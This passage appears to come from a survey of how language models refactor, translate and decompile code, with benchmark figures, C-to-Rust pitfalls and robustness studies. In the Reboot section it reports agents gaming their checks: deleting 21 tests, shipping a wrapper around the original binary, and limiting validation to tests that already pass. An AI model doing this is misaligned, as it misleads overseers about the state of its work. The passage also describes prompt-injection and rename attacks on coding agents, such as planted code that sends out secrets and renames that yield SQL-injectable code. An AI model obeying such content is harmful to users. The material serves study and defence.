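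*REFINE* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, August 2026) tested much newer models on real Java files instead of short exercises. In its system, a program first scans a file for code smells, patterns such as an overlong method that often indicate poor design. The system turns the list of smells into a plan, has a language model rewrite the file, and scans the result again. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote 450 files from 15 open-source projects. The number of detected smells fell by 68% to 73%, depending on the model.

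The researchers compared the text of the old and new versions of the 1,350 rewritten files, checking for example whether each new file still had the same public methods, which code in other files can call. They did not compile or run the rewritten files.

| Feature still present after the rewrite | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public method signatures | 93.3% | 86.2% | 94.2% |
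| Exception handling | 95.8% | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| Conditional constructs | 90.0% | 86.0% | 87.8% |
| Critical assertions and failure calls | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| "Complete" static check | 88.0% | 81.8% | 90.0% |

The last row reports a static check, so it shouldn't be compared with Dristi and Dwyer's 65% to 81%, which are rates of equivalence. A static check can expose some faults. For example, if a rewrite deletes a public method that another file calls, the project will normally stop compiling. But a static check can't show that the remaining code calculates the same thing. Reversing the comparison in `highest_price` would keep the signature and the conditional but make the function return the opposite result. The "complete" check also doesn't cover everything in the table, because it passed far more files than the check on assertions did.

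That assertion figure is suspicious too. All three models passed on exactly 257 of 450 files, although they edited very differently. Among the outputs that reduced smells, Gemini removed 562 methods and GPT-5.5 removed 142. The exact tie suggests that the figure reflects the files, the workflow or the way the check counts assertions, rather than the models' edits. The same models also received 150 of the files with a simpler request to reduce the smells. All of these rewrites passed the assertion check, but none passed the "complete" check. Until someone compiles and tests the files, neither result is strong evidence about the code's behavior.

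The median rewrite added or removed 14 lines with the plan and 65 with the simpler request. With the plan, 92% of rewrites kept all public signatures, compared with 75% with the simpler request. A specific list of problems apparently leads models to change less code and do less damage to its interface.

### What the repository benchmarks measure

An agent that refactors a repository has to find every place affected by a change and edit it consistently. It can usually run the project's tests as it goes. But tests alone can't show whether it did the job, because the untouched repository passes them all. Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, call this flaw "Blindness". The benchmarks of 2026 therefore add a second check that the requested change took place, and each does so in its own way:

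- *SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) takes 1,099 changes to single methods from 18 Java projects. A separate tool examines the new code for the requested kind of refactoring, such as moving a method to another class.
- *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) has 100 large refactorings in six languages. Automatic rules search for code patterns that should have disappeared or appeared.
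- *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 170 refactorings in seven languages, with tests that also check the new structure.
- Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* includes 70 refactoring tasks. A language model grades each result against a list of requirements that experts wrote.
- Hong and colleagues use 20 migrations, in which an agent replaces a repository's programming language, framework, platform or build tools throughout.

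| Benchmark | Size of a task | Agent or model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Refactor* | One method, sometimes moved between files | GPT-5.1-Codex | 75.5% successful |
| *CodeTaste* | 91.5 files on average | GPT-5.2 | 76.0% pass the tests |
| *SWE-Bench ProMax* | 11.5 files on average | Best model tested | 41.2% successful |
| *SWE Atlas* | Several files | Claude Fable 5 | 54.8% successful |
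| *SWE Refactor Bench* | A whole repository | Eight models together | 5.4% successful |

Many failed refactorings are incomplete edits, so a score of 41% does not mean that the other 59% broke the program. GPT-5.1-Codex succeeded on 138 of 167 single-step refactorings in *SWE-Refactor* but only 13 of 33 that combined two steps, such as extracting a method and then moving it. Most of its failures came from doing only part of the job or making a different change from the one requested. In *SWE-Bench ProMax*, unsuccessful agents changed too few files. An agent that copies logic into a shared module without deleting the original leaves a duplicate, which is poor refactoring but may not change the program's behavior.

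*CodeTaste* gives the clearest separate figures for behavior. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.2 passed the tests on 76% of tasks, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini on 47% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 43%. Thillen and colleagues examined individual cases and found that GPT-5.2 made targeted edits, whereas Sonnet 4.5 often used a single command to replace a piece of text everywhere. Such a command can also change the same word in an unrelated function or in a string. GPT-5.2 ran the tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, so more testing does not explain its lead.

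These pass rates are generous. A repository could enter *CodeTaste* if it had at least ten tests and 30% of them passed, and a refactoring counted as correct if it did no worse than the worst of several test runs of the original code and the human version. Some failures may be unfinished work, since GPT-5.2 reached the $11 spending limit on 14 of the 100 tasks.

The scope of the request affects the result here too. When the agents were told in only a few words which part of the code to improve, they tended to make small changes and rarely broke the tests. When they were asked to write a plan first, the three OpenAI and Anthropic models made changes two to three times as large, and test-pass rates fell by up to 23 percentage points, except for GPT-5.2's. The best agent's score for matching the human developers' choices rose from 7.9% to 15.1%, but that score measures judgment more than faithfulness,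 since many different refactorings can be valid.

*SWE Atlas* also shows how refactoring produces misleading context. Most models left comments that still described the old structure. Scale AI classes documentation as "nice to have", so a task can count as solved even if those comments remain. Scores on this benchmark are rising quickly. On a sample of 30 tasks, Claude Opus's score rose from under 20% with version 4.1 to 45% with version 4.7, eight months later.

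### Whole-repository migration

The largest tasks also have the strictest check on behavior. Hong and colleagues ran eight models at various effort settings, for a total of 520 runs, and gave each run between 6 and 30 hours to complete a migration. A model first checked whether the old technology was gone, and 340 runs passed. The new version then had to match outputs recorded from the original on every test, with an average of more than 6,000 tests per task. Of the 340 runs, 252 failed at least one test.

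That left 88 runs. Six more agents then each spent an hour looking for a difference that the tests had missed. A difference counted only if an agent could show it with a test that passed on the original and failed on the migrated version three times in a row. The agents found such a test for 60 of the 88 runs, leaving 28.

Of the migrations that passed every fixed test, 68% still behaved differently from the original somewhere, compared with about 7% of the passing refactorings in Dristi and Dwyer's study. The comparison is not controlled. A large system has far more behavior to preserve than a short function, the migrations replaced the underlying technology, and the six agents could target weak points that random inputs rarely reach. But both figures measure how often code that passes its tests has still changed behavior, which a reviewer needs to know, and they suggest that passing tests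 is much weaker evidence of preserved behavior in larger tasks.

Of the 340 runs that replaced the old technology, 58% passed at least 99% of the tests, but only 26% passed them all.

### False descriptions and embedded instructions

None of these benchmarks adds false names or comments to the code. But an agent working in a repository reads more than the function it is changing. It may also open neighboring files, documentation, issues (reports and requests that users post, often publicly) and rule files (standing instructions for coding agents, written by the project's maintainers). Some of this text describes the code and some contains requests or instructions, and the two kinds can mislead an agent in different ways.

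The agent can check a false description by running the code. An embedded instruction, such as the earlier example of a comment to leave out a length check, contains no claim to test, so the agent has to judge whether whoever wrote it has the right to give orders.

Ignoring every instruction found in the repository would not work, because the maintainers wrote the rule file for agents to follow. Someone who changes that file gains the maintainers' authority over the agent. An issue is even harder to classify, because the user may have asked the agent to carry out the request in it, but a stranger wrote the text and could have added something the user never noticed.

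In refactoring, a false description can also act as an instruction. Suppose a comment wrongly says that a length check is redundant because the caller has already made it. An agent asked to simplify the function has a good reason to delete the check, although nobody told it to. A test harness can catch the deletion if it tries an input that is too long. It offers less protection against an instruction to act outside the program, such as sending a file to another computer, because the rewritten code may still behave correctly.

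### Harmless renames that lead to flawed code

Context can also mislead a model without containing a false claim or an instruction. *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) showed this with an attack on coding assistants. An attacker with permission to change a shared project renames variables or functions in one file, without changing what the program does. When another developer later asks an assistant to write new code, the assistant automatically includes the edited file in its prompt, and the model's answer is worse.

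To measure the effect, the researchers gave eight models a programming problem with three solved problems as context, and told them to follow the style and naming of the context. A search program then tried one renaming after another in the solved problems until the model's answer was wrong or the search ran out of attempts. They used only problems the model had solved correctly without the attack.

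On two sets of ordinary problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the search succeeded in 84% of cases on average. It succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 on 92% of HumanEval+ problems and 98% of MBPP+ problems, and against GPT-4.1 on 82% and 41%. On a third set, the new code had to pass its functional tests but contain a security flaw. The average success rate on this harder task was 52%, with 40% for Claude and 50% for GPT-4.1.

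We can infer little about ordinary renames from these worst-case figures. The attack on Claude took an average of 145 queries per HumanEval+ problem, or roughly one wrong answer for every 150 queries. For security flaws, it took 4,690 queries per problem, or about one success for every 12,000 queries. Some of the wrong answers may be unrelated to the meaning of the new names, because a long search will find occasional failures anyway. Choosing the renames strategically raised the success rate on ordinary problems by at most 9 percentage points over trying them without guidance, so most of the success came from repeated attempts. However, an attacker who can copy the victim's setup has time to make many attempts.

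Štorek and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on GitHub Copilot. After they renamed one variable in a web application, Copilot wrote a search feature that passed user input to the database without making it safe, which it had not done before the change. This happened consistently across several sessions, even when they moved the variable to another file. They reported the problem, and GitHub has since fixed that specific case.

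In the three security cases the researchers examined closely, the flawed code looked reasonable but lacked a check that the normal answer contained. Other errors were just as easy to overlook. For example, one function Claude wrote failed only on single-element lists. If renames caused errors like these in refactoring, the existing tests might well miss them.

But *XOXO* tested models that were writing new code, so its results don't carry over directly to refactoring. A model that refactors a function can see the checks already in it and only has to keep them. Differential fuzzing could also expose the error by comparing the model's output with the original. To test whether the attack works on refactoring, a tester could make matched versions of the neighboring files by renaming identifiers in them, and leave the code to be refactored unchanged.

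### How the wording of a request affects an agent in a poisoned repository

In the studies so far, the danger is that the agent writes flawed code. But an agent that works in a repository also runs code, some of which may be malicious. In August 2026, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (*Beyond the Payload*) took 20 real repositories and added code that tries to send a secret to an outside server. They tested whether the user's request affects how often this code succeeds. All the tests ran in isolated containers with a simulated server.

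The study varied the task, the wording of the request and the extra rules given to the agent. The task was to set up the project, run its tests, fix a bug or add a feature. The request used either a standard wording or one of three styles based on prompts posted on social media: chatty and vague, very short and indirect, or vague and full of typing errors. The agent had no extra rules, ordinary ones, or ordinary ones plus security rules. Combined with two ways of planting the code in each repository, these variations gave 1,920 runs, all with OpenAI's Codex agent and GPT-5.4.

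The task made the largest difference:

| Task | Runs in which the secret was sent |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Set up the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

When the task was to run the tests, the planted code was in a test file that the agent had been told to execute, and agents rarely questioned it. In a closer analysis, they warned the user in 8% of these runs but in 31% of project setup runs, although they had read the planted file in most runs of both kinds. Running the tests was also the riskiest task in smaller trials with GPT-5.5, with another agent, OpenCode, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, the most resistant combination overall.

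The wording of the request mattered much less. In the closer analysis, the attack succeeded in 24.2% of runs with standard wording, 20.6% with chatty wording, 19.4% with very short wording and 26.2% with error-filled wording. Only the reduction for very short requests was statistically significant by itself (p = 0.036), and it would not be significant after Holm's correction for the three comparisons with the standard wording. Every condition also used the same 20 repositories, so the runs are less independent than their number suggests.

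Zhu and colleagues give two conflicting explanations for the possible benefit of a short request. The agent may have to explore the project more thoroughly and so discover the planted code, or it may do less work and never reach that code. Their data fit the second explanation better. Agents with short requests read the planted file about as often as the others and raised slightly fewer warnings, though they should have raised more if they had discovered an attack. In one pair of runs on the same repository, the agent with the standard request ran six test commands and triggered the planted code, while the agent with the short request ran two and did not.

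That would be a poor reason to give a refactoring agent vague instructions, because an agent that runs fewer tests also checks its own work less. Security rules were not a reliable remedy either. With them, the agent warned the user more often, but they did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the planted code had run.

None of the four tasks in this study was a refactoring. Agents normally check a refactoring by running the tests, and running tests was the riskiest activity in the study. But the agents that fixed bugs could also run tests, and they had the lowest rate. The rate for refactoring could therefore fall anywhere in the study's range, and it probably depends on how much of the test suite the agent runs.

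## Translating between programming languages

A model translating code into another language can copy an expression exactly and still change what the program does, whereas a line left alone in a refactoring keeps its meaning because the language stays the same. For example, `a + b` looks the same in C, Rust and Python, but the languages differ in what happens when the sum is too large for a fixed-size integer. In C, unsigned integers wrap around and signed overflow is undefined. Rust wraps or stops the program, depending on the compiler settings, and Python produces a bigger number.

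### Where meaning gets lost

Integer width causes some of the least visible errors. C widens small integers, usually to 32 bits, before it calculates with them, and Rust does not. Hassnain found that this difference broke a function that packs four bytes into one 32-bit number. The C code shifts the second byte 8 places to the left, the third 16 and the fourth 24, then combines all four. The Rust version, from the system FLOURINE, shifts each byte while it is still 8 bits wide, with an operation that drops whole multiples of 8 from the shift distance. Shifts of 8, 16 and 24 places therefore move nothing, and the function just adds the bytes. For the bytes 24, 211, 56 and 46, the C function returns 775,475,992 and the Rust function returns 337.

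Overflow rules also differ. Unsigned arithmetic in C wraps by definition, and checksums rely on this. In Rust, a plain multiplication that overflows stops the program in a debug build but wraps in an ordinary release build, so a translation can crash in debug and pass every test in release. A faithful translation has to request wrapping explicitly, and careful testing covers both builds.

Text is a third source of trouble. A C string can hold bytes in any encoding, but Rust's `String` type accepts only valid UTF-8, the most common Unicode encoding. If a model turns every `char *` into a `String`, the program works on English text but may crash on a file in an older encoding. Hassnain found crashes of this kind. In a related fault, RustMap's translation of the compression tool bzip2 changes every input byte from 128 upward to 255.

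The two languages also report errors differently. C's input and output library records a failure in an indicator inside the stream (Hong and Ryu, *Forcrat*, 2025), whereas Rust's library returns the error from the call itself. A C program can check the indicator much later, or never, so the translator has to decide at each call whether to stop, pass the error on or ignore it. When memory runs out, C's `calloc` returns a null pointer, which the program can test for, but Rust's `vec!` normally ends the program.

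Replacing a library call with handwritten code can introduce bugs. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) warns that translations that split file paths with string operations can mishandle relative paths, repeated slashes and characters that Unicode can encode in more than one way.

Sometimes the source code lacks information that the target language requires. Rust code has to specify how long an array is, what type a pointer points to and whether a value may be absent. C often leaves these details implicit, and *From C to Idiomatic Rust* (2026) describes recovering them as a semantic task rather than a syntactic one. The model has to infer them from how the code uses each value, but it may rely on names and comments instead, which can be misleading.

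### A worked case: reading a number

This C function reads a quantity that a user has typed:

```c
long quantity(const char *s) {
    return strtol(s, NULL, 10);
}
```

A natural Rust translation uses the standard parser and returns 0 if it fails, because `strtol` also returns 0 when it finds no number:

```rust
fn quantity(s: &str) -> i64 {
    s.parse().unwrap_or(0)
}
```

But `strtol` skips leading spaces, reads as many digits as it can and ignores the rest. Rust's parser rejects the whole string if any character is out of place. The last column shows what happens if the model's translation removes the spaces before parsing.

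| Input | C, `strtol` | Rust, `parse` | Rust, `trim` then `parse` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"12"` | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| `" 12"` | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| `"12 boxes"` | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| `"3.14"` | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| `"boxes"` | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `"99999999999999999999"` | 9223372036854775807 | 0 | 0 |

The C results assume that `long` has 64 bits, as it does on Linux but not on Windows.

All three versions will pass a test suite that tries only one valid number and one non-numeric word, or a fuzzer that generates only well-formed numbers of moderate size. A fuzzer that generates arbitrary strings of three printable characters finds the difference almost at once, since about 9% of them start with a digit from 1 to 9 and have at least one non-digit after it. To reproduce the C behavior, the translation has to skip leading spaces, read an optional sign and the digits, stop at the first other character and cap the result.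 This code is longer and uglier than `parse`, so a model that generates typical Rust will tend to avoid it.

### Fifty-one harmless changes to the source

Weiss and colleagues, at Bosch Research and the University of Magdeburg, measured how much the form of the C code affects its translation. Their 50 files contain 76 functions and average 40 lines. The system works in a loop:

1. The model receives the C code, with instructions to translate it into Rust and keep all identifiers.
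2. The Rust compiler and a tool that flags suspicious code check the answer. Any errors go back to the model.
3. Once the code passes, differential fuzzing compares the C and Rust functions for a fixed time. If they differ, the model receives the input that shows it.
4. The translation succeeds if the fuzzer finds no difference. After five answers without success, the system gives up.

The table gives pass@5 for GPT-4o mini, with each complete run of the loop as one attempt.

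| Answers allowed per run | Compiles | Passes the fuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

The first round of feedback produced nearly all of the improvement. It removed most compilation errors, but about a fifth of the files still had no translation that passed the fuzzer. Translation almost always succeeded for files of up to 500 tokens and mostly failed for those above 1,000.

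Feedback also narrowed the gap between models. On a single run without feedback, GPT-4o mini succeeded about 50% more often than Phi-4, a small open model. With feedback, the lead shrank to 13%. The newer reasoning models o3-mini and GPT-5 mini started from a higher level and also gained about 20% from the first round. All these figures may be somewhat too high, because the same fuzzer guides the repair and tests the final translation.

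The researchers then applied 51 perturbations to the C code, at six levels:

| Level | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Comments and indentation | 14 | Add typing errors, remove comments, translate them into German and back |
| Identifiers | 16 | Add typing errors, change the naming style, shorten names to `a`, `b`, `c` |
| Declarations | 9 | Insert constants or dead code |
| Functions | 6 | Move code into new functions, change signatures |
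| Equivalent constructs | 2 | Exchange `for` and `while` loops |
| Logic and expressions | 4 | Repeat a condition, rewrite it with De Morgan's law |

Most of the perturbations, including the changes to identifiers and comments, hardly affected GPT-4o mini. With feedback, the average pass@5 over the altered versions was practically the same as for the unchanged files. Without feedback, it was 0.01 lower. Performance clearly dropped only when a language model had moved blocks of code into new functions. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the more complex control flow leaves more room for error.

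An average can hide large differences between versions of one file, so the researchers also computed a pessimistic and an optimistic score. They drew 10,000 random sets of 20 versions and took the lowest and the highest result for each file. For example, a file that always translates correctly in its original form and with new indentation, but never with shortened names, has a pessimistic score of 0 and an optimistic score of 1. The pessimistic score suits someone who has a single version of the code and cannot check the result, while the optimistic score suits a system that can translate several versions and keep one that passes an oracle.

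Varied inputs can help such a system because a model may repeat the same mistake when given the same text, and a harmless change can lead it to a different solution. The optimistic pass@5 was up to 9% higher than the score on the unchanged files. Part of this gain may come simply from making more attempts, since GPT-3.5 Turbo translated 44 of the 50 unchanged files at least once in 20 runs.

A system that chooses among many attempts also depends more on its oracle. If each wrong translation has a 2% chance of passing the fuzzer, the chance that at least one of 20 independent wrong translations passes is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The system should therefore test the chosen translation again on fresh inputs.

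Weiss and colleagues wanted changes that occur in real projects, not attacks, so none of their 51 perturbations is designed to mislead. Changing `lowest_price` to `lowestPrice`, `lowset_price` or `a` removes or blurs a true cue, but none of these names suggests that the function returns the highest price. The robustness that the study found therefore does not extend to names that misdescribe what a function does.

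### Robustness figures for later models

The December 2025 review of AI-for-code security by Wu and colleagues examines whether large language models withstand altered source code better than older translation models do (research question 13). One of its two tests runs the translated programs, covering Java to Python and Python to Java, with changes that exchange loops, rewrite expressions, reorder code or exchange conditions. The drops in success rate are averages over five wordings of the request, so they can't always be recalculated from the success rates.

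| Model | Java to Python: original → altered | Drop | Python to Java: original → altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.1% → 83.9% | 5.8% | 79.8% → 75.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.2% → 79.6% | 7.8% | 80.3% → 74.8% | 6.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 82.4% → 76.0% | 7.8% | 74.6% → 69.7% | 6.6% |
| o3 | 88.9% → 78.4% | 11.8% | 82.1% → 74.0% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.0% → 76.5% | 13.1% | 55.8% → 38.4% | 38.3% |
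| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.2% → 73.9% | 13.3% | 79.5% → 71.6% | 10.0% |

The language models lost less than the older specialized models. Surprisingly, the three reasoning models (o3, Qwen3 and Gemini) lost more than the other three.

Qwen3's collapse when translating Python to Java came mostly from the format of its answers, not from errors in meaning. The test framework expected a bare static method, and Qwen3 often ignored that requirement. Such format problems can distort a whole benchmark. *CodeTransBenchmark* (Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models that run on local hardware, using 67,071 translations. Better extraction of the code from the models' answers changed measured accuracy by a relative average of about 53%. Comparing published success rates therefore requires knowing how the testers treated correct code in the wrong format.

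The other test in Wu and colleagues' review, translation from Java to C#, includes an attack that alters identifiers. Under this attack, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 28.9 to 25.9 and o3's from 16.8 to 11.9. The scores are BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that an answer shares with a reference translation. If a model faithfully carries an altered name into the C# code, its translation will match the reference less closely even if the program behaves correctly, so these drops are weak evidence of any change in behavior.

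### False names and comments: no direct test

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a translator on code with deliberately false names or comments and then run the translated code. The closest evidence is about true comments and neutral names.

*Revisiting the Role of Natural Language Code Comments in Code Translation* (Gupta, Meena and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 80,000 translations of some 1,100 programs, with and without comments that a language model had added. The comments' effect on the success rate ranged from a 90% relative loss to a 435% relative gain. Such extremes come from low starting rates. The 435% gain took DeepSeek-Coder-V2 from about 10% to just over 50% when it translated Go into C. When GPT-4o mini both wrote the comments and translated the code, the comments changed its success rate by less than 8% in 18 of 20 language pairs.

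GPT-4o mini translated 97% of uncommented C programs correctly into C++, but only 67% after Mistral 7B, a weaker model, had commented them. Poor comments may have misled GPT-4o mini, but Mistral 7B could also have damaged the code while adding them. In one published example, the commenting model also moved a pair of parentheses, so it evidently retyped the program instead of only adding to it.

In one case from the same study, accurate comments led CodeLlama to change a program's design when translating it from Java to C++. The program printed a pattern of any requested size, character by character, and CodeLlama translated it correctly without the comments. The added comments called the pattern a "grid", which suggested a data structure that the source didn't have. CodeLlama then declared an array called `grid` with 100 rows and 100 columns, stored the pattern there and failed on anything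 larger.

Neutral names have had small and mixed effects. Chakraborty, Ghosh and Gupta (2025), in *LLM Based Long Code Translation using Identifier Replacement*, replaced long names with placeholders such as `id_1` before translation and restored them afterwards, hoping that shorter code would help the models. On programs of at least 2,000 tokens, GPT-4o mini's success rate fell from 17.0% to 14.5% for 1,717 C++ programs and from 21.3% to 20.5% for 577 Java programs. It rose from 33.3% to 40.0% for Python, but the sample had only 37 programs.

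A false name may do less harm in translation than in a task that asks what the function returns, because a translator can often copy an operation such as `price < result` symbol by symbol. The danger is probably greatest where the translator has to decide something that the source code leaves open. Suppose a C program keeps compressed data in a buffer called `text`. The name is harmless in C, but a model that trusts it when translating to Rust may choose `String`, and the translated program will then reject most compressed files.

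A fuzzer would probably catch that error, because almost any realistic input exposes it, but it would not catch a false name that the model carries over into otherwise correct Rust. A direct test would use the matched versions described earlier and focus on functions that require such choices about types, missing values or units.

### Whether to keep the source's bugs

Suppose a C billing program gives a discount on orders above 100 dollars, but the discount in the company's price list applies to orders of "100 dollars or more". A translator that notices the difference has to choose whether to keep the program's rule or follow the price list.

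One reason to keep the bug is that other software may depend on it, as with `highest_price`. Stored invoices and customers' expectations may depend on it too. Keeping it also makes the translation testable. If the model is allowed to make repairs while translating, any mismatch between the two programs could be an improvement or a mistake, and someone has to investigate each one. The team can still fix the discount afterwards, in a separate change that a reviewer can understand.

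Those who favor repair can reply that owners often translate C to get rid of its bugs, and that nobody wants a faithful copy of a security hole. Under the definition of equivalence, a translator can fix a buffer overflow, because it is undefined behavior and there is nothing to preserve. The disagreement is about behavior that is well defined but wrong, like the discount.

By default, models seem to keep most such bugs. In *Unlocking LLM Repair Capabilities Through Cross-Language Translation and Multi-Agent Refinement* (2026, first presented in 2025), Luo, Klein and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 translate faulty competition programs into other languages, where it might find them easier to repair. Before any repair, they compared each program's test results in the old and new languages. Of 4,318 test cases with wrong answers, 3,881 (90%) had the same outcome after translation. One faulty program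 can account for many of these cases. The sample also favors bugs that survive translation, because the system translated only those that the model had already failed to fix directly and was therefore unlikely to fix by accident.

Translation did remove other faults. A missing semicolon in C disappears in Python, and a program that used too much memory in C fitted within the limit in Rust. Very few programs that gave wrong answers became correct. When the model translated its repaired programs back into their original languages, it broke 7.56% of the fixes.

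The oracle used in a repair loop can push a model to fix the source program's bugs or to reproduce them, and whoever chooses the oracle may not notice that they are deciding this. If the loop compares the translation with a list of expected outputs, the model will correct the source's behavior wherever the list disagrees with it, but if the loop compares the translation with the running C program, the model will have to reproduce the bugs. In one defect from Hassnain's re-test, in a small buffer library, the Rust is right and the C is wrong, but it still counts as a defect because the C is the oracle.

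The strongest evidence that models repair code when they translate it comes from security results. Wu and colleagues had six models translate 199 working programs for security-related tasks. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found vulnerabilities in 80.3% of the originals and 65.0% of the translations. For example, models consistently replaced insecure random number generators in Python with secure ones. The judge makes mistakes, but it assessed both the originals and the translations.

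Letting a model repair code as it translates is risky when names are misleading. If the model changes code to match function names, it will fix bugs in accurately named functions but break correct functions whose names are wrong. This is another reason for the model to preserve the behavior and report the mismatch, as in the `highest_price` example. If the team then approves a repair, it can record an input on which the original and repaired code differ, so that the harness expects only that difference.

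### What translators achieve in 2026

Recent models translate nearly all small programs correctly. The best evidence comes from Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*. They took 519 C programs from the public benchmark behind the translator VERT and had GPT-6-Sol translate them into Rust. They then compiled both versions to LLVM IR, an intermediate language that compilers for C and Rust share. AI agents wrote proofs that the Rust program can do only what the C program is allowed to do. The proof checker Rocq verified each proof, so the results don't depend on trusting the agents.

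The proofs cover 486 of the translations, or 94%, without any bound on how long the programs run. The researchers found inputs that show a real error in three others, and the remaining 30 are undecided. A validation with GPT-6.1-Sol took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. Hassnain found defects in 48 of 305 translations that VERT had released for programs from this benchmark. The two studies used different selections and checks, but the gap is large enough to suggest progress. However, the programs are short and public, and a model may have seen many of them in training.

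In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) used teams of Claude Code agents to translate six large interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. Their system, Reboot, first removes features from the C program one group at a time, producing a series of simpler programs that all run. For the JavaScript interpreter mujs, the simplest version can only print a piece of text. The agents translate that version, then restore the features step by step and test the program at every stage.

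Each translation had to pass a test suite that the agents could see. The researchers had also written separate tests that the agents never saw.

| Interpreter | Lines of C | Visible tests passed | Unseen tests passed | Human interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awk (text processing) | 6,000 | 279 of 279 | 160 of 203 (79%) | 1 |
| picoc (C) | 8,000 | 154 of 154 | 139 of 200 (70%) | 4 |
| gnu-bc (calculator) | 8,000 | 134 of 134 | 99 of 126 (79%) | 1 |
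| wren (Wren scripts) | 8,000 | 851 of 851 | 134 of 146 (92%) | 8 |
| mujs (JavaScript) | 17,000 | 187 of 187 | 163 of 218 (75%) | 4 |
| pocketpy (Python) | 23,000 | 83 of 83 | 125 of 203 (62%) | 11 |

Together, the six translations passed every visible test but failed a quarter of the unseen ones. Each took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780, which is cheap for a working draft of such a program. None could replace the original without much more testing.

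The visible tests did not reveal a large difference between two translations of mujs, the first made with the step-by-step removal of features and the second without it. Both versions passed all 187 visible tests. On a public set of 9,853 JavaScript conformance tests, the first passed 84% and the second 36%, even after the researchers had repaired a small problem with its test harness.

Wang and colleagues also put 20 known vulnerabilities back into mujs and translated the result. The Rust version eliminated 14, turned four into less dangerous failures such as a controlled crash, and kept two, in which endless recursion exhausts the stack. Most of the 20 were memory errors, which safe Rust prevents. Two were logic errors that corrupted no memory, and these also disappeared, but the model may have remembered the corrected code, which is public. The translation also replaced the interpreter's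 garbage collector with reference counting, which never frees objects that refer to each other in a circle. A long-running script could use more and more memory even while its output stayed correct.

The agents needed supervision throughout. In the mujs translation, the checking agent removed 21 tests it should have updated. The worst behavior occurred when agents translated pocketpy without the step-by-step method. In the first attempt, the translating agent produced a program that just called the original C binary. In the second, the managing agent told the checking agents to validate only the tests that already passed.

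## Recovering source code from obfuscated and compiled programs

Obfuscators disguise information such as a program's original names, types and loops, and compilers discard some of it. A model recovering the source code has to reconstruct part of this information and guess the rest, whereas a model translating C into Rust can read it directly.

### What obfuscators and compilers take away

| Information | What compilation does | What obfuscation does |
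|---|---|---|
| Names | Discards the names of local variables, and often those of functions | Replaces names with ones such as `a` or `_0x5e1f19` |
| Types | Reduces a structure to bytes at fixed distances from an address | Hides the purpose of a type behind a meaningless name |
| Control flow | Unrolls loops, merges functions and removes code that has no effect | Scrambles the order and adds branches that never run |
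| Strings | Usually leaves them readable | Encodes them, to be decoded at run time |

Control-flow flattening is the standard way to scramble the order. Take a function with three steps, which multiplies a price by a quantity, adds 5 dollars for shipping and then adds 20% tax:

```python
def bill(price, count):
    total = price * count
    total = total + 5
    return total * 1.2
```

A flattened version puts each step in its own branch inside a loop. A state variable, here `s`, decides which branch runs next:

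```python
def f(a, b):
    s = 2
    while True:
        if s == 0:
            return c * 1.2
        elif s == 1:
            c = c + 5
            s = 0
        elif s == 2:
            c = a * b
            s = 1
```

The steps now appear in reverse order, but the state goes from 2 to 1 to 0, so they still run in the original order. For a price of 10 and a quantity of 3, both versions calculate 30, then 35, then 42. If a model loses track of the state and adds the shipping after the tax, the code it writes will return 41.

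Real obfuscators make the state harder to follow. They may calculate its next value with convoluted arithmetic or add opaque predicates, which are conditions that always give the same result but look as if they might not, such as `a*a >= 0`. They also hide text, so `print("Paid")` may become `print(d(7))`, where `d` decodes entry 7 of a string table.

### Why a model has to invent part of its answer

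A conventional decompiler such as Ghidra or Hex-Rays follows fixed rules. Kohli and colleagues describe how it converts machine code to an intermediate form, traces the flow of data and control, infers types, and prints C-like text called pseudo-C. When the rules don't determine an answer, it prints a placeholder, such as `undefined4` for a four-byte value of unknown type.

Pseudo-C might contain the expression `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)`, which reads four bytes starting 40 bytes after the address `a1`. To turn this into ordinary C, a model has to supply a structure and a field, perhaps `order->discount`. Neither name is in the binary. The model may also have to declare the structure, and if its declaration puts `discount` at byte 36, the program will read the wrong data.

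Placeholders are easy to see and often stop the code from compiling. Liu and colleagues found that leftover placeholders and similar artifacts were involved in 43% of Ghidra's compilation failures and 28% of Hex-Rays'. All but one of the model-based systems that rewrite pseudo-C removed between 40% and 98% of these artifacts. However, an invented field such as `order->discount` looks just like a correctly recovered one, so the reader has no particular reason to check it.

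A field, type or called function counts as introduced if its name appears in neither the decompiler's output nor the original source. Among functions recovered from GitHub projects, 53% of those that compiled and had an introduced name behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of those that compiled without one. Harder functions may lead to both more introduced names and more mistakes, but the gap remained among functions of similar length. In a manual check of 60 outputs, only 12% of introduced names referred to something that did not exist. The rest were new names for real things or replacements for them, most often a standard library function called instead of the project's own.

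### Testing recovered functions on new inputs

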